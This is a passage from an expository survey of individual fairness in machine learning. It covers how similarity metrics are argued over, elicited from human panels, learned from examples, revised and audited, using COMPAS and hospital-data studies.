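Let $A$ be an ideal applicant, $B$ Bridget, $C$ Claire before the second test and $C^+$ Claire after it. Fleisher reasons that the measure would have to satisfy

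$$d(A,B) = d(A,C), \qquad d(A,B) = d(A,C^+), \qquad d(A,C^+) < d(A,C).$$

The first two equations make $d(A,C)$ and $d(A,C^+)$ equal, which contradicts the third.

One premise of this argument is that indecision means equal distance from the ideal. But the Lipschitz condition doesn't require the college to rank applicants. The college could put Bridget and Claire 0.2 apart because their achievements differ in kind, and put the two versions of Claire 0.01 apart. It could then favour either woman by up to 20 percentage points, while the retaken test could change Claire's chance of admission by at most one percentage point.

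Part of the objection still holds, because charity work and science prizes give no reason to choose 0.2 over 0.4, and the choice determines how differently the college may treat the two women. Fleisher considers replacing distances with a partial ranking by similarity, but such a ranking wouldn't record how large the differences are.

### Asking people to compare cases

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) starts from a human arbiter who can recognise unfairness but cannot state a formula for it. People find it hard to put a number on the distance between two applicants, so the method relies mostly on questions such as "is Owen or Petra more like Nadia?" Enough answers rank everyone by distance from Nadia. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for only a few people. If two of them are 0.2 and 0.3 from Nadia, everyone ranked between them must be between 0.2 and 0.3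 away. Ilvento's contribution is mainly mathematical, and it assumes that the arbiter's answers are good enough to base a metric on.

Jung and colleagues do without a measure altogether. They show a person two cases and offer four answers: treat the two alike, treat the first at least as well, treat the second at least as well, or no constraint. If someone answers that $x'$ should do at least as well as $x$, the model must satisfy

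$$\mathbb{E}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}[h(x')] \le \gamma + \alpha_{xx'},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[h(x)]$ is the chance of a favourable decision for $x$. The allowance $\gamma$ is the same for every pair, and $\alpha_{xx'}$ is any excess beyond it. The algorithm minimises prediction errors while keeping the average excess below a limit $\eta$, giving more weight to constraints that more people asked for.

This would detect the fold. If a panel had said that Nadia should do at least as well as Owen, her score of 0.4 would be 0.1 below his 0.5, which is more than the allowance of 0.05. The panel's answers also don't have to fit a single scale, which avoids Fleisher's last objection.

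Jung and colleagues tried the method with 43 undergraduates, who each judged 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. In this trial the students decided only whether the two defendants in a pair should be treated equally. They saw each defendant's race and criminal record but not whether the person had reoffended.

The students disagreed widely. For some, the algorithm could remove much of the unfairness they had identified with few extra errors, while for others every improvement added many. With $\gamma$ set to 0.3, students who had asked for about 16 constraints each ended up with models whose error rates differed by as much as eight percentage points. Enforcing the students' judgements also tended to narrow the gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants. That slightly eases the concern about biased judges, but the students were not people whom COMPAS affected,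 and the researchers tested the models only on the training data.

### Learning the measure from examples

Other methods turn people's judgements into a formula that covers new cases. In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) learn a distance like SenSR's, but replace $I-P$ with a matrix $M$ that sets how much each feature and combination of features counts. Their first method takes groups of examples that someone considers similar and gives no weight to the main directions in which members of a group differ. Their second takes pairs labelled similar or dissimilar and chooses $M$ so that similar pairs are close together. Models that used the learned measures were fairer on three tasks prone to racial or gender bias, but the measures still depend on who picked the examples.

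*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) learns its measure from ratings of one person at a time. People find comparisons easier than ratings, but organisations often already have past ratings. For a lender, these would be its loan officers' earlier judgements, so using them could bring the officers' prejudices into the measure that is supposed to reveal them.

*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) separates the question of who is similar from the question of how far similar people's scores may differ. A measure usually combines the two. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants from cards that left out race. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Shah fitted a matrix $M$ to the majority's answers for each group.

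Sixty other people then judged whether the gaps between similar defendants' risk scores were acceptable. The typical Black respondent was equally likely to accept or reject a gap of 0.039. For the typical white respondent, that gap was 0.063. Statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether this difference was more than chance. The two groups also judged different sets of defendants, so the difference might come from the cases instead of the respondents.

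### Publishing the measure and revising it

Publishing the measure, as Dwork and her co-authors wanted, would expose the cruder tricks, since anyone could see that a measure based on application numbers puts Nadia and Owen at distance 1. It wouldn't reveal the fold, because the fold leaves the measure unchanged. Reviewers also need to know which pairs the measure covers. Shah points out that if a rule compares people only within their own community, a model can satisfy it by scoring everyone in one community 0 and everyone in another 1.

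Revising the measure means changing people's scores, and Shah calculates by how much. If $h_u$ and $h_v$ are two people's current scores and $\rho(u,v)$ is the largest gap the new rules allow between them, directly or through a chain of other people, the smallest possible value of the largest change to anyone's score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{u,v}\bigl(|h_u - h_v| - \rho(u,v)\bigr),$$

or zero if nobody exceeds the limits. Two people with scores of 0 and 0.4 who may now differ by only 0.1 have to move to 0.15 and 0.25.

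Leaving a dispute over who is similar unresolved can require much larger changes to the scores. Suppose a lender gives five applicants scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the scores of similar applicants may differ by at most 0.05. One side argues that the first and second applicants are similar, as are the third and fourth, while the other argues for the second and third, and the fourth and fifth. The lender can satisfy either side by changing each score by at most 0.1. To satisfy both, it has to fit all five scores into a range 0.2 wide. Even with the range that keeps the largest change as small as possible, 0.4 to 0.6, the first and last scores change by 0.4.

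Public revision remains largely untested. In the experiments by Jung and colleagues and by Shah, the researchers chose the panels and features, and nobody subject to the scores could dispute the result.

### How much difference an audit allows

As with SenSeI, results depend on how close two people must be to count as similar. Suppose the limit is a distance of 1, similar people's scores may differ by at most 0.1, and two people have scores of 0 and 1. If the two people are 0.99 apart, each score has to move by 0.45, but if they are 1.01 apart, neither score has to move.

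The permitted difference in scores also affects the result, as *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* showed in June 2026. The researchers studied networks that make several predictions about hospital patients, such as the risk of death and the length of stay. Their audit draws two patients at random, takes the score for one task from the first patient and for another task from the second, and measures how far the gap exceeds a tolerance $\delta$:

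$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\; |p_i(x) - p_j(y)| - \delta)\bigr].$$

In this formula, $\delta$ limits the difference in scores, although the researchers describe it as a limit on which people count as similar. The two patients don't have to be alike, so the study is better evidence about how to compare audits than about whether similar patients get similar treatment.

Auditors commonly derive the tolerance $\delta$ from distances inside the model they are testing, so a network that spreads patients further apart gets a more lenient audit. On one set of intensive-care records with four prediction tasks, four training methods produced average tolerances between 0.275 and 0.416. A gap of 0.35 would pass under the most lenient of these and fail under the strictest.

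On a second hospital data set, the researchers replaced these tolerances with a fixed value of 0.06. One of the seven methods moved from last to first, and another from sixth to third. But the new ranking is not secure either, because the first- and fifth-placed methods had biases of 0.300 and 0.316, and bias varied by up to 0.015 between runs.

The measured bias also depends on the value of the fixed tolerance. On the first data set, raising it from 0.15 to 0.45 cut the measured bias of the best method from 0.283 to 0.093, although the model hadn't changed. That method ranked first throughout, but two others with almost equal results swapped places. The researchers recommend choosing the tolerance once, from reference data, before comparing any models. They acknowledge that choosing the reference data still requires judgement.

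A fixed tolerance doesn't prevent a model from passing by shrinking all its scores towards one half. Shah tested this on COMPAS with the formula

$$h_\alpha(x) = \tfrac12 + \alpha\bigl(h(x) - \tfrac12\bigr).$$

The table compares it with training a model to meet the two panels' tolerances. *Brier loss* is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Predicting 50% for everyone gives a Brier loss of 0.25.

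| Model | Accuracy | Violations | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a loose tolerance of 0.10 | 68.1% | 22.1% | 0.211 |
| Trained with the panels' tolerances | 67.2% | 3.4% | 0.218 |
| Loose model, scores shrunk to a tenth ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 0% | 0.244 |

For this comparison Shah changed some of the features, so the distances no longer directly represent the annotators' judgements. Shrinking the scores has the same effect either way. Two defendants who scored 0.7 and 0.4 now score 0.52 and 0.49, a difference within both panels' tolerances. A court that detains everyone above 0.5 still detains the first and releases the second.
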